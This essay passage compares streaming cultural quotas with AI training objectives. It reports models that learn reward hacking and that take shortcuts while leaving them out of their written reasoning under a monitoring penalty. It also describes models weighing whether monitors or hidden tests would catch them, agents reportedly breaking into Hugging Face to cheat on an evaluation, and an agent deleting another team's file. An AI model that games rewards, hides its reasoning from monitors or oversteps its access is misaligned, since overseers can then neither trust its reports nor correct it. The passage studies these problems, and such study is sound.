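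Selection works like re-ranking. The model writes several answers, a second model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If only 2% of a model's answers are acceptable, a batch of 16 will contain none about 72% of the time. Re-ranking has the same problem when the shortlist contains too few French films. The scoring model can also be systematically wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so the scoring model may learn to reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. A quota measured in thumbnails creates a similar problem, since a service can meet it by adding European titles to the bottom of the page.

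In training, the method most similar to a tuned objective is Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University published in 2023. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give answers that people rate highly. Safe RLHF uses separate ratings for helpfulness and harm, and maximizes helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. A Lagrange multiplier rises when average harm exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't, like the self-adjusting bonus for French films. Because the limit applies to the average, enough harmless answers can offset a very harmful one. An average is often the better choice for a cultural quota, but it is a poor safeguard against instructions for making a poison, so a developer would want a filter as well.

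Training can also change behavior it wasn't meant to change. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained language models to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. Successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably helped the cheating spread. The closest example in streaming is much milder. Netflix's homepage model changed the balance between films and series without anyone intending it.

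Such a change is hard to trace to its cause when a model has many rewards at once. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A streaming service that had added a bonus for French films could ask the same question about its own pages.

Cheating is not inevitable in a trained model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports December 2026 results from the safety company Gray Swan, which tested AI agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one example, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The gap suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a company builds and trains its model, although the scores don't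 show which methods made the difference.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers monitor this text for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google analysed it to estimate the effect of this kind of training.

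According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), with the penalty in place, language related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% by the end.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the drop in wording was. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at first and the 26% increase applies to all shortcuts.

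| | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these assumptions, openly discussed shortcuts fell by only about a tenth, and silent ones quadrupled. Someone monitoring only the wording would have thought the problem had more than halved.

In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change in wording. Shortcuts also became more common, but that could have happened without the penalty as training went on.

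No one has found a recommender that learned to meet a cultural quota in an unintended way, but here a learned system did something very similar. The penalty was meant to reduce shortcuts, but it was based on mentions of them, and only the mentions became less frequent. The model did not have to plan this. Training reinforces whatever lowers the penalty, and leaving out a few words can be easier than solving a hard problem properly.

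An auditor can see when a homepage is padded with European titles and give the padding little weight. Google's penalty was worse in this respect because it damaged the evidence an auditor would use. A regulator would cause the same problem by fining radio stations for every English song in their own logs and then using those logs to check the quota.

Written reasoning may become less useful even if developers never penalize it. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports an OpenAI study that found reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its reasoning text, and stronger base models can do more without writing anything down. The study used imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a similar trend. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)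 found in pre-release tests that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Cheng notes that Gemini models generally have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's do, so the figures from Google's run may not hold for other companies' models.

### The case for building values in

These failures don't justify optimizing engagement alone. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), Stray, Halevy and colleagues, a group that included staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, suggest that it may be impossible to build a system that avoids the bad without also defining the good. A recommender has to optimize something, and a rule against false stories doesn't tell a news service which true ones to show.

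They also argue that everyone affected by a recommender has a stake in its design, including people who make the content and people who never use the service. This fits the case for quotas, since an engagement score reflects only the viewer.

Stray and colleagues acknowledge that values can conflict. Entertaining content may satisfy a viewer tonight while informative content would do more for her over several years, and what is good for each individual may be bad for society. They offer no general theory for resolving such conflicts, and they list fair ways of defining values among the open problems. A quota resolves the conflict by legislation. One advantage is that a parliament has to answer to voters, whereas Stray and colleagues refined their list of values with about 40 participants from the member organizations of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group.

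The weakness of legislation is that it tends to target what a regulator can count. Stray and colleagues recommend measuring outcomes with the methods of social science. For example, a service could ask viewers after a year whether they had come to enjoy French drama, which it could not learn by counting French thumbnails. But surveys are slower and easier to dispute than counts, so they would be more useful for revising a quota than for enforcing one.

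### Where the comparison breaks down

Software can measure compliance with a narrow value like a quota once the labels are reliable, but no database lists which of a model's answers are honest. So if a company with good labels still can't meet a 30% quota, that is a bad sign for anyone hoping to guarantee honesty in the same way, while a company that does meet it has only solved a much easier problem.

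An ordinary recommender also has no model of its regulator. It predicts plays and watch time, and nothing in its inputs describes Arcom or the date of the next audit. Language models, however, can reason about who is checking them. Apollo Research published the reasoning of a model that had been told not to use code for intermediate steps. The model considered whether anyone would notice, concluded that a monitor might, and decided to obey. In another task, a model considered whether hidden tests would catch what it had done.

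The ability of learned systems to manipulate a measure is fairly new. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial Goodhart aside in 2022 because the models it studied were too weak to do this. In July 2026, according to Goodfire, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. A recommender is a poor guide to agents like these. The managers of Montreal's radio stations, who knew the rules and the regulator and looked for a gap between them, may be a better one.

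Finally, a government can deter a company with fines because the company has money to lose and managers who can weigh the risk. A penalty in training may look the same in a formula, but it works by changing the model, which has no money to lose. Laws about AI therefore have to act through the companies, and the evidence from quotas applies directly to such laws. Suppose a regulator fined developers for every shortcut that their models mentioned in their reasoning. A developer could reduce its fines by training its model not to take shortcuts, which is hard, or by training it not to mention them. With the second method, the developer could report far fewer mentions while the model took as many shortcuts as before.
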